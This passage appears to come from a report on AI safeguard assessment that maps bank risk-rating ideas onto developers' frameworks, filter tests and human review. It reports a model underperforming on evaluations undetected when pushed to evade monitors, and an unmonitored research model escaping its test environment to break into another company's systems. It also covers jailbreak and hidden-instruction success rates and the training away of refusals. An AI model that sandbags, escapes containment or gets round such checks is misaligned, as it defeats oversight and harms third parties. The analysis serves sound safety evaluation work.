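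A model could even fail an evaluation on purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to. The company had instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the result does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, but it does make a poor score harder to interpret. The Preparedness Framework suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

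In Google's process, wrongly rating a model below the threshold is more dangerous than wrongly rating it above, because models above the threshold get more scrutiny and those below it are exempt from the residual assessment. The exemption also rests on weak evidence, since a poor test result is only a weak sign that a model lacks a capability, while a good result is strong evidence that it has one. Auditors avoid this problem by doing some testing even where they rate the risk as low. Google's alert thresholds provide some protection, and the company may apply safeguards to models below the thresholds for other reasons. It might still be worth giving a random sample of those models a short residual assessment to see what the capability tests missed.

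**The Hugging Face breach.** OpenAI made the dangerous mistake in July 2026. One of its internal research models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

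In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Defenders of the inherent rating recommend this, and it is sensible when the ratings are right. In this case, a model lacked a safeguard it needed because an inherent rating was too low.

OpenAI then required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring everything its most advanced models produced in research and staff use. In effect, the company now assumes that the risk is high regardless of the individual rating. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This is expensive, but it costs much less than acting on an assumed maximum risk by shutting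 a service down.

The breach also shows that observing a model without its safeguards can cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber abilities. Stripe gathered its evidence by letting through some frauds on its own platform, whereas part of the harm from OpenAI's test fell on another company. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the incident is unusually direct evidence of how much difference those safeguards make, but nobody would choose to collect such evidence regularly.

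### Whether refusals belong to the model

Before switching the safeguards off, a developer has to decide which parts of the system are safeguards. An output filter is easy to classify because it is a separate program, but a model's refusals are harder to classify because they come from the same weights as its abilities.

Google lists safety training among its mitigations, and OpenAI describes trained refusals as one layer of protection. Both companies therefore put refusals on the safeguard side, and the choice makes a large difference to the ratings. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Astra receives 1,000 requests of that kind and refuses 915, and an output filter then stops 80% of the remaining 85. Seventeen harmful replies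 get through. The two ways of counting are:

| | Requests that would succeed without safeguards | Control effectiveness | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as a safeguard | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17 |
| Refusals count as part of the model | 85 | 80% | 17 |

Both rows are valid. The first shows what would happen if somebody found a reliable jailbreak and the filter also failed, and the second shows what would happen if only the filter failed. A bank that buys the model might reasonably use the second, which fits COSO's definition, but the bank would then need another way to record its dependence on the supplier's training.

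Other effects of training are harder to remove, even in theory. OpenAI says it improved Astra's behaviour through changes that ranged from the earliest stage of training to how it graded the model's answers. It cannot simply switch those changes off. A version that rarely refuses requests is a separate model, produced by different or additional training, and it may differ from the public model in other ways. Tests on that version therefore only approximate how the public model would behave without safeguards.

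OpenAI's account of the Safeguards Report also does not clearly separate a model's abilities from its safeguards. The claims that could support such a report include the claim that a model cannot carry out tasks by itself. This is a limit on ability, so one would expect to find it in the Capabilities Report. A developer that counted it in both reports would make the auditors' mistake of crediting one control twice.

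"Ability without safeguards" could mean several things, so a practical solution is for developers to name the safeguards that the test leaves out, an approach that worked for banks. A second tester could then reproduce the conditions from a description such as "ability without refusals, filters or account checks".

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it. The developer's output filter, monitoring and account checks do not cover copies run on other people's computers. The model's trained refusals remain in the weights, but a user with some skill can train them away. Google acknowledges that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it.

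When a developer publishes a model's weights, e in the formula falls towards zero and residual risk approaches inherent risk. Residual risk may stay somewhat lower, because removing refusals takes some effort and large models need expensive hardware. But the developer would be unwise to lower its residual risk rating much for safeguards it can't maintain. A bank that ran its customer-service model on downloaded weights could still add its own filter and human review. These would protect the bank's customers, but not people harmed by others who downloaded the same model.

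When a developer publishes a model's weights, the inherent rating is also the best available estimate of the residual one, so the dispute over the two ratings mostly disappears. The rating has to come from a test of how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for the test to include further training of the model if the company plans to publish the weights. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological and cyber misuse. Even this copy remained below the company's High threshold, and it added little to what people could already do with other downloadable models.

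This was a demanding test, and a developer that publishes weights without one is relying on safeguards that users can remove. The result is still only a lower bound, because other people may find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. The developer can't recall the copies or add a safeguard to them, so a test that would justify a few months of monitored service may not justify a permanent release. Google also allows itself weaker security if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That may be a sound decision, but the benefits don't reduce the risk, so an overseer should see the residual rating separately.

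### Arguments over the frameworks

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a model's inability to cause severe harm doesn't have to be maintained, as a safeguard does. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was true, nobody had to trust a filter or risk overestimating how well a safeguard worked. Thresholds also give developers time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Thresholds also save effort on models that could do little harm.

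The argument becomes weaker as models improve. Astra is above OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, so the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. Its capability rating mainly indicates how much harm could result if those safeguards failed.

Some developers have not adopted capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that 12 policies included safeguards for released models but only nine included capability thresholds. At least three developers therefore promised safeguards without saying what level of capability would require them.

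Critics often call the thresholds vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer five-step process and the lower "tracked" levels. But the reviewer points out that Google separates the two levels for weapons of mass destruction only by the words "significant" and "severe", and does not explain the difference in practice. The threshold for evading oversight is even vaguer, and the reviewer thinks it may be the most important one to get right. Vagueness matters more here than on a bank's scale, because a bank that hesitates between "medium" and "high" rates the controls either way, whereas Google's choice can determine whether anyone writes a safety case.

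AI developers also have an incentive to understate risk. A developer that finds its model below a threshold can release it sooner and at lower cost, just as a bank unit that understates its inherent risk avoids monthly tests. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, praises many of its features but argues that the critical thresholds are too high. It also warns that the framework works only if OpenAI follows its intent and does not game the measurements.

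At both companies the final decision is internal. The GovAI reviewer complains that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree, and that it mentions outside experts only "as needed". OpenAI names its decision-makers, but its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessments would be most useful to an overseer if they produced an outside estimate of what a model can do with named safeguards switched off, before the company has decided to release it.

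## How much credit an output filter deserves

An output filter is easier to rate than most safeguards because it is a separate program. Testers can send the same requests to the same model with the filter on and with it off, and count the harmful replies each time. A bank, by contrast, cannot rerun last year's payments without its checks. But the test produces a percentage, and an overseer can easily give the filter more credit than that percentage supports.

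### How a filter decides what to block

The filter is a classifier that scores each reply for likely harm and blocks those that score above a chosen cut-off. Suppose the bank's customer-service model writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong. With a cut-off of 0.9, the filter might block 60 wrong replies and ten correct ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it might block 90 wrong replies and 200 correct ones, and with a cut-off of 0.2 it might block 98 wrong and 1,500 correct. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 30 more wrong replies but also blocks 190 more correct ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only eight more wrong replies and blocks another 1,300 correct ones.

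Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this score passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer. A second filter checks the user's request. The researchers chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks without refusing more than a set share of harmless test conversations.

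An early version of this system refused about 44% of real traffic because its designers prioritized resistance to attack. Few companies could run a service that refused so much, so a high test score at such a strict setting is of little use unless the developer keeps that setting after launch. An overseer should check that the deployed filter uses the same cut-off as the tested one.

A developer may still choose to be strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

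The share of harmless requests in the test also affects how good a filter looks. In *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), a filter set to the middle of three strictness levels caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 6.7% of harmless ones. Nine out of ten requests it blocked were harmful, which implies that about half the test requests were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of a public service, the same filter would block 600 harmful requests in a million and about 67,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would then be harmful.

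### Measurements with the filter on and off

The table gives results with the filter on and off from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on the model's abilities and safeguards. Control effectiveness is the share of successful attempts that the filter removes.

| Test | Attempts that succeed with the filter off | With the filter on | Control effectiveness |
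|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons questions (Sharma and colleagues) | 86% | under 5% | over 94% |
| Sample of human testers' attempts (Sharma and colleagues) | about 14% | 0.5% | about 96% |
| Hidden instructions, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions, Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% |
| Hidden instructions, Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | 0.09% | 70% |

The first test used 5,681 attempts of kinds that the researchers had excluded from the filter's training. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The last three rows cover attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In those rows, the filter checks the model's input rather than its output, but the arithmetic is the same.

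Filtering takes less computing than it did in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a check that uses very little computing screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more demanding classifier. The system adds about 3.5% as much computing as the earlier design did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, some of them perhaps correctly.

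For the second row, a developer could truthfully say that 99.5% of attempts failed with the filter on, but the filter only reduced the success rate from 14% with it off to 0.5%. About 84% of attempts failed even against a version of the model with no safety training, partly because testers had changed the questions so much. The model's own training stopped a few more.

The success rate with the filter off also shows how much each model depends on the filter. Opus 5 with the filter and Sonnet 5 without it have similar success rates, 0.39% and 0.3%. If the filter failed, the rate for Opus 5 would rise about sevenfold, while the rate for Sonnet 5 would not change. An overseer who saw only the two residual figures could not tell which model needed its filter. Defenders of a separate inherent rating make this argument, and in this case the inherent and residual figures both come from tests.

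Both rates measured with the filter off still reflect other controls. The models kept their trained refusals throughout, and in Anthropic's 2026 tests some other filters stayed on too. The rate with the filter off also depends heavily on how testers choose the attempts. The 86% is high because Sharma and colleagues had discarded attempts that failed against a model without safety training. An overseer can use the 86% to judge the filter, but not to predict how often users will obtain something harmful.

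When success rates are low, it takes a large test to measure a filter's effect. In Sonnet 5's second setting, where it answers without reasoning first, the success rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when testers turned the filter on. This difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts is probably due to chance.

Testers must also decide what counts as a block. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI models that screen genetic sequences, found that one model refused 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones, while another refused 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of harmless ones. Counting those refusals as detections changed the measured detection rate about tenfold. A refusal keeps the user from getting an answer but does not show that the model recognised the danger.

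### From one attempt to fifty

Suppose a filter misses 4% of harmful requests, so it gets 96% credit per attempt. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, chance of failing every time, and so about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If they need eight different answers to do any harm and try up to 50 times for each, their chance of getting all eight is 0.87⁸, or about 33%. The next table assumes that every attempt would succeed without the filter.

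| What the rating counts | Success with the filter | Control effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4% | 96% |
| One user who wants one answer | 87% | 13% |
| One user who needs eight answers | 33% | 67% |

The filter is the same in all three rows. An overseer who takes "96% effective" to mean that it stops 96% of people, rather than 96% of attempts, gives it far too much credit.

Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's results show. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. If each attempt had independently had the measured 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios, but it did so in 18. The attacker evidently succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, so the 87% in the example is probably too high for a typical target and too low for a weak one.

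Even so, the filter deserves less credit when its effect is measured per scenario instead of per attempt. It reduced the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded from 31 to 18, which is 42% effectiveness compared with 78% per attempt. For Opus 5, the number fell from 27 to 11, or 59% compared with 85%. Anthropic points out that its test deliberately favors the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the target as well and risk detection with repeated attempts. A bank that closes an account after five blocked attempts would cut the 87% to about 18%, at least for people who cannot open another account.

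The security-testing company Gray Swan reports success rates after one, ten and 15 attempts, which is a better format than a single percentage. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. On the newest system, testers found one in about 198,000 attempts, or one in roughly 1,700 hours of work. That is about ten months for one full-time attacker or one month for a team of ten. The filter looks almost perfect when measured by attempts, but measured by hours it is a serious obstacle that a well-funded group might overcome.

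One discovery is also too few to rank systems. The previous version had five discoveries in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about half the time. The newest system may well be better, but this comparison is only weak evidence of that.

The bank limits harm per year, so its residual rating should count harmful events per year. The filter's miss rate per reply works well for accidental errors, because nobody is repeatedly trying to get one through. If the model would give 1,000 wrong answers and the filter misses 4%, 40 reach customers.

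The bank should use the rate per user to estimate harm from deliberate misuse. Suppose 20 customers a year try to trick the model into promising them compensation in writing, with up to 50 attempts each. The bank would expect about one success if it used the rate per attempt, but 17 if it used the rate per user. It should estimate the two harms separately and add their costs.

### When test requests differ from real ones

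Control effectiveness is an average over the requests in the test, so it changes when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the bank's filter catches 99% of misquoted fees and 60% of misstated loan terms. If nine errors in ten concern fees, it catches 95% overall. If a new loan product makes the two errors equally common, the same filter catches 79.5%, and the share of errors that reach customers rises from about 5% to 20%.

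Wrongful blocks vary in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs of two filters so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On real traffic, the filters refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably among chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic. A bank's filter could have a low overall rate of wrongful blocks and still wrongly block a large share of replies to customers in debt.

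Missed harm is harder to sample, because attackers can try requests that aren't on any fixed list of questions. Anthropic warns in its system card that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic's filters caught essentially every harmful example in one of the company's own sets of cyber requests, but it doesn't expect them to be perfectly robust. Test results also depend on the testers' skill. The paid participants who tested one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside that programme did.

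A high percentage may also come from a narrow test. After outside researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The number is good evidence that the company fixed the reported problem, but it does not apply to unreported techniques.

### Filters that change, and traffic they never see

Even a sound measurement of a filter goes out of date when the developer changes the filter. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, and replaced it in August with one that blocked far fewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful requests, but its announcement does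 not say how often the filter misses them, so an overseer cannot tell whether residual risk rose.

Outsiders have noticed unannounced changes of this kind. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes a public tracker, reports that models' scores change from day to day and treats this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. The bank has another reason to retest, because its supplier may replace the model behind the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of filter was 78% effective with one model and 85% with another.

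The bank could keep a fixed set of requests to check whether performance has changed, and a second set of recent ones to check whether the fixed set still resembles its traffic. It should run both sets on a regular schedule and whenever the model, the filter or the cut-off changes.

A test of the filter also doesn't cover traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors who helped train its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access over eleven months. The setting also switched off the logs that would have revealed the gap. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk "very low", which it later corrected to "low".

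Because of the mistake, the company could observe part of its inherent risk over a long period. It used another AI model to search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This suggests that few contractors wanted to do harm, although the search may have missed some cases. Contractors may also behave differently from the public, so the result doesn't show that the filter was unnecessary for everyone else.

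### Harms that no single reply contains

An output filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect some harms. If the customer-service model offered refunds more readily to one group of customers than to another, every reply could still be polite and accurate, and only a comparison across thousands of conversations would show the unfairness. The filter's effectiveness against that harm is zero, however well it catches wrong answers.

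The same is true of some deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that its investigators disrupted in seven areas, including influence campaigns and fraud. A post from an influence campaign may look like an ordinary person's opinion. In outside tests of Fable 5.1, one team reported 11 possible failures. All of them consisted of requests that Anthropic's policy allows, so a filter that classified each request correctly would have blocked none of them. Four of the 11 contributed to a working attack.

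Developers also limit what each filter covers. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, although separate filters may deal with some of them. An overseer therefore needs a separate effectiveness figure for each harm, with zero for any the filter doesn't cover. A single percentage would repeat the mistake of the unit that applied 95% to refunds its filter never checked.

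### What to state beside the percentage

Rating both inherent and residual risk helps more with output filters than with most controls in banking, because testers can observe the system with the filter off and with it on. The filter-off rate keeps assessors from crediting the filter for attempts that would have failed anyway, and it shows how much would get through if the filter stopped working. The critics' complaint that nobody can observe the uncontrolled state is weak here, although no on/off test measures how many people will try to misuse the system or how much damage they would do.

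Comparing inherent and residual risk is misleading when a developer presents a rate per attempt as if it were a reduction in harm. There is no common standard to prevent this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that developers and overseers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

The bank could give its overseer an entry like this one, with invented figures:

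> On 2 November we asked the current model 1,000 loan questions from last quarter's chats. With only the filter switched off, 120 replies were wrong. With it on, at the cut-off we use for customers, the filter let through nine wrong replies and blocked five correct ones. The filter covers 98% of chats. We have not tested customers who try repeatedly to get round it, and it does not detect unequal treatment.

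From this the overseer can work out that the filter removes 92.5% of the errors in the chats it covers, or about 91% across all chats. With only 120 errors in the test, the true rate for covered chats could be anywhere from about 86% to 96%. The overseer also knows what to ask for next, starting with a test of how the filter handles customers who keep trying.

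## How much credit human review deserves

The unit that runs the customer-service model rated its human review "substantial", the top mark on its scale. People who give such a rating usually assume that the reviewer catches a large share of the errors, and the residual risk depends heavily on that share. Suppose the model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 20, while one who catches 40% leaves 120, six times the residual risk that the bank reported.

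Many organisations depend on such a reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Researchers sometimes have to assume the catch rate too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates officials checking US food-benefit payments flagged by an AI system, and assumes that they correct 80% of the real errors. A plan that used AI flags alone worked in 17 jurisdictions if officials corrected 60% of those errors, and in 21 if they corrected all of them.

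### Approving, sampling and stopping

"Human review" covers at least three arrangements, and each affects risk differently. In one, the employee must approve a refund before the bank pays it. An error the employee catches then does no harm, so the control effectiveness is the employee's catch rate, at least for the refunds that reach them.

An employee who samples replies after they are sent prevents very few individual errors. Reading 1% of the 10,000 replies would turn up about two of the 200 wrong ones, and customers would already have seen both. Sampling is much better at cutting short a continuing fault. Suppose new loan terms make one reply in ten wrong from Monday morning, and the employee reads 50 of that day's replies. Even if they recognise only 40% of the errors they read, they have an 87% chance of noticing at least one by the evening.

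The power to stop the system limits the size of a loss if somebody notices the problem in time. A model that could pay out £1 million a day in wrong refunds would pay about £21,000 if somebody stopped it after half an hour, and about £333,000 if it ran unwatched for an eight-hour night.

Some AI agents act too quickly for practical human oversight. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, published a paper on such agents with banks and technology firms, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action before the agent carries it out. If software does the verifying, a bank should rate the checkpoint as a software control and give no credit for human review.

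### What the reviewer needs

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites the argument that a clinician's presence is not enough. The clinician also needs the knowledge to judge the output, the mental room to think about it, authority over the decision and a real chance to intervene. The bank's employee needs much the same:

- information besides the model's own answer, such as the customer's payment history
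- time to use it (four employees working seven hours each would have ten seconds for each of 10,000 outputs)
- enough skill to recognise a misstated loan term
- authority to refuse a refund without asking a manager whose targets depend on speed
- a reason to disagree, which is missing if the bank measures only how fast they work and nobody ever traces an error back to them

An employee who lacks any one of these may catch very little. For example, someone who sees only the model's draft can judge whether it is polite but cannot tell whether the fee in it is right.

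### How many errors reviewers catch

Even a well-placed reviewer is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The most evidence comes from medicine. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range applies to each error, the catch rate was only 25% to 35%. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

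Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. Since only half of their cases came with faulty recommendations, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, though, so part of the drop may come from the lack of good advice rather than from bad advice.

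Human reviewers do worse in software. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session with one permission request swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

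Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so a programmer at work might take more care. But having less at stake would not easily explain why the testers did worse as the session went on. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue.

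**Approval rates.** Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 200 errors and assumes the reviewer never rejects a correct output.

| Errors caught | Outputs approved | Errors that get through |
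|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.2% | 20 |
| 40% | 99.2% | 120 |
| None | 100% | 200 |

An overseer could hardly tell the first two reviewers apart by their approval rates. Users' permission settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, so human approval has no effect in them. Even if users caught 90% of dangerous commands in the other sessions, approval would stop at most 68% overall, assuming dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions.

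### Reviewers who reject correct answers

A reviewer can also add errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

It is less clear that the physicians improved on the AI's answers. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. But they also settled on a wrong answer in 67 decisions where the AI was right. That left 128 wrong answers, compared with 92 if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Treated as a control on the AI, the physicians had an effectiveness of about −39%, which falls outside a scale from 0 to 1.

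This evidence does not justify dismissing the physicians. The questions were multiple-choice items from public benchmarks, which suit an AI model, and the same system correctly answered only 62% of open-ended questions from newer case reports. Physicians may also be better at avoiding the most dangerous mistakes, which an error count does not show. But a bank that records only the errors its employee catches would miss this effect.

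Some studies understate how often wrong AI advice misleads reviewers, because they divide by all cases rather than only those where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They changed a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, which the study calls the rate of automation bias. The 560 include all the assessments where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Correct advice led experts to fix a wrong judgement in 29 assessments, fewer than the 38 where wrong advice misled them.

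The same applies to a trial in which reviewers did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With the AI, they corrected their own diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and lost accuracy in 0.6%. Only 12 readings, or 0.2%, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so this harm occurred in one in ten of the readings where it was possible. With a less accurate model, the same pathologists might well have had far more than 12 such readings.

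### Where review worked

Review seems to work best when the reviewer has information that the AI system lacks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. A clinician checking a note of their own consultation can compare it with their memory of what the patient said, whereas a doctor checking an AI diagnosis often has only the case file that the AI used. Omissions were harder to spot than mistakes, because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

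The clinicians also had time to edit each note, which took them an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that pace, the bank would need 750 hours of work to review its 10,000 outputs.

Evidence that the AI system supplies is a poor substitute for the reviewer's own. In 48 decisions in the dermatology study, the physicians had the right answer and the AI a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The gap is wide, although the numbers are small. *From model failure to system harm* also describes an older randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

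*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on what reduces over-reliance on AI. Explanations help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. The bank could ask its employee to read the customer's account and choose a refund before the model's proposal appears. This would take longer and would not prevent all over-reliance, since the dermatology physicians also answered first and still abandoned 17 of those 48 correct answers.

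Experience also helps reviewers catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers. When it was right, both groups scored about 80%. A bank that gives refund approvals to its newest staff should expect results closer to the lower figure.

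Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, but only 3% of individual commands. A plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, and it comes before the user has grown tired of clicking. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, though it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because some rejections must be matters of taste.

### Why nobody can simply switch the reviewer off

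The bank could partly replicate a filter's on-off test by counting the errors in the model's outputs before the employee sees them, which in the example would be 200. This count is useful, but the bank can't infer from it what would happen without the employee, because the bank would then use the model differently.

Without the employee, the bank might, for example, let the model pay only refunds of up to £20 without approval, in which case 200 errors would cost little. Or it might give the model more work because the service would be faster. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses that adopted its automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they chose to adopt it, so the mode may not explain the whole increase. If the bank's model took on 25% more cases, the 200 errors would become 250 without any change in the model. Anyone giving an inherent rating for human review therefore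 has to state how the bank would use the system without the employee.

The employee's catch rate also depends on how many errors there are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which analyses the time AI saves, has an example in which checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error means ten hours of lost time. A full check is worth the time only if the error rate is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Below that, even a conscientious reviewer has reason to skip some lines. An AI reviewer given the error rate checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted, and people may behave differently from both.

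This weakens the formula, which treats e as fixed while the inherent risk changes. Suppose the employee catches 60% of 200 errors, which leaves 80. The supplier then improves the model so that it makes only 50 errors, and the employee, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 20% of them. The inherent risk has fallen by 75%, but the residual risk only by half, to 40 errors. If the bank still assumed a 60% catch rate in its self-assessment, it would report 20 remaining errors.

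The error rate also affects how far the trials apply to ordinary work. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial were faulty, as were nearly a quarter of the drafts in Biro's, whereas the bank's employee sees one error in 50 outputs. If people look harder when errors are common, these studies overstate how alert reviewers are in ordinary work. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command in a long session, is closer to the bank's situation, and it had the lowest catch rate.

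A bank also can't work out how much review it needs from the inherent risk alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system was better at signalling which cases it might have got wrong.

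### Planting known errors

The bank can measure its employee's catch rate without removing the employee. It puts unmarked outputs it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue and counts how many the employee rejects. If the employee approves one, the bank has to withdraw it before it reaches a customer. In its own test, Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

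A modest number of planted errors is enough to correct a badly wrong rating. If the employee catches 45 out of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If they catch 20, it is probably between 26% and 55%, and the bank can no longer claim 90%. Adding 50 errors to 10,000 outputs raises the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%, which should not make the employee much more watchful, though adding 500 might.

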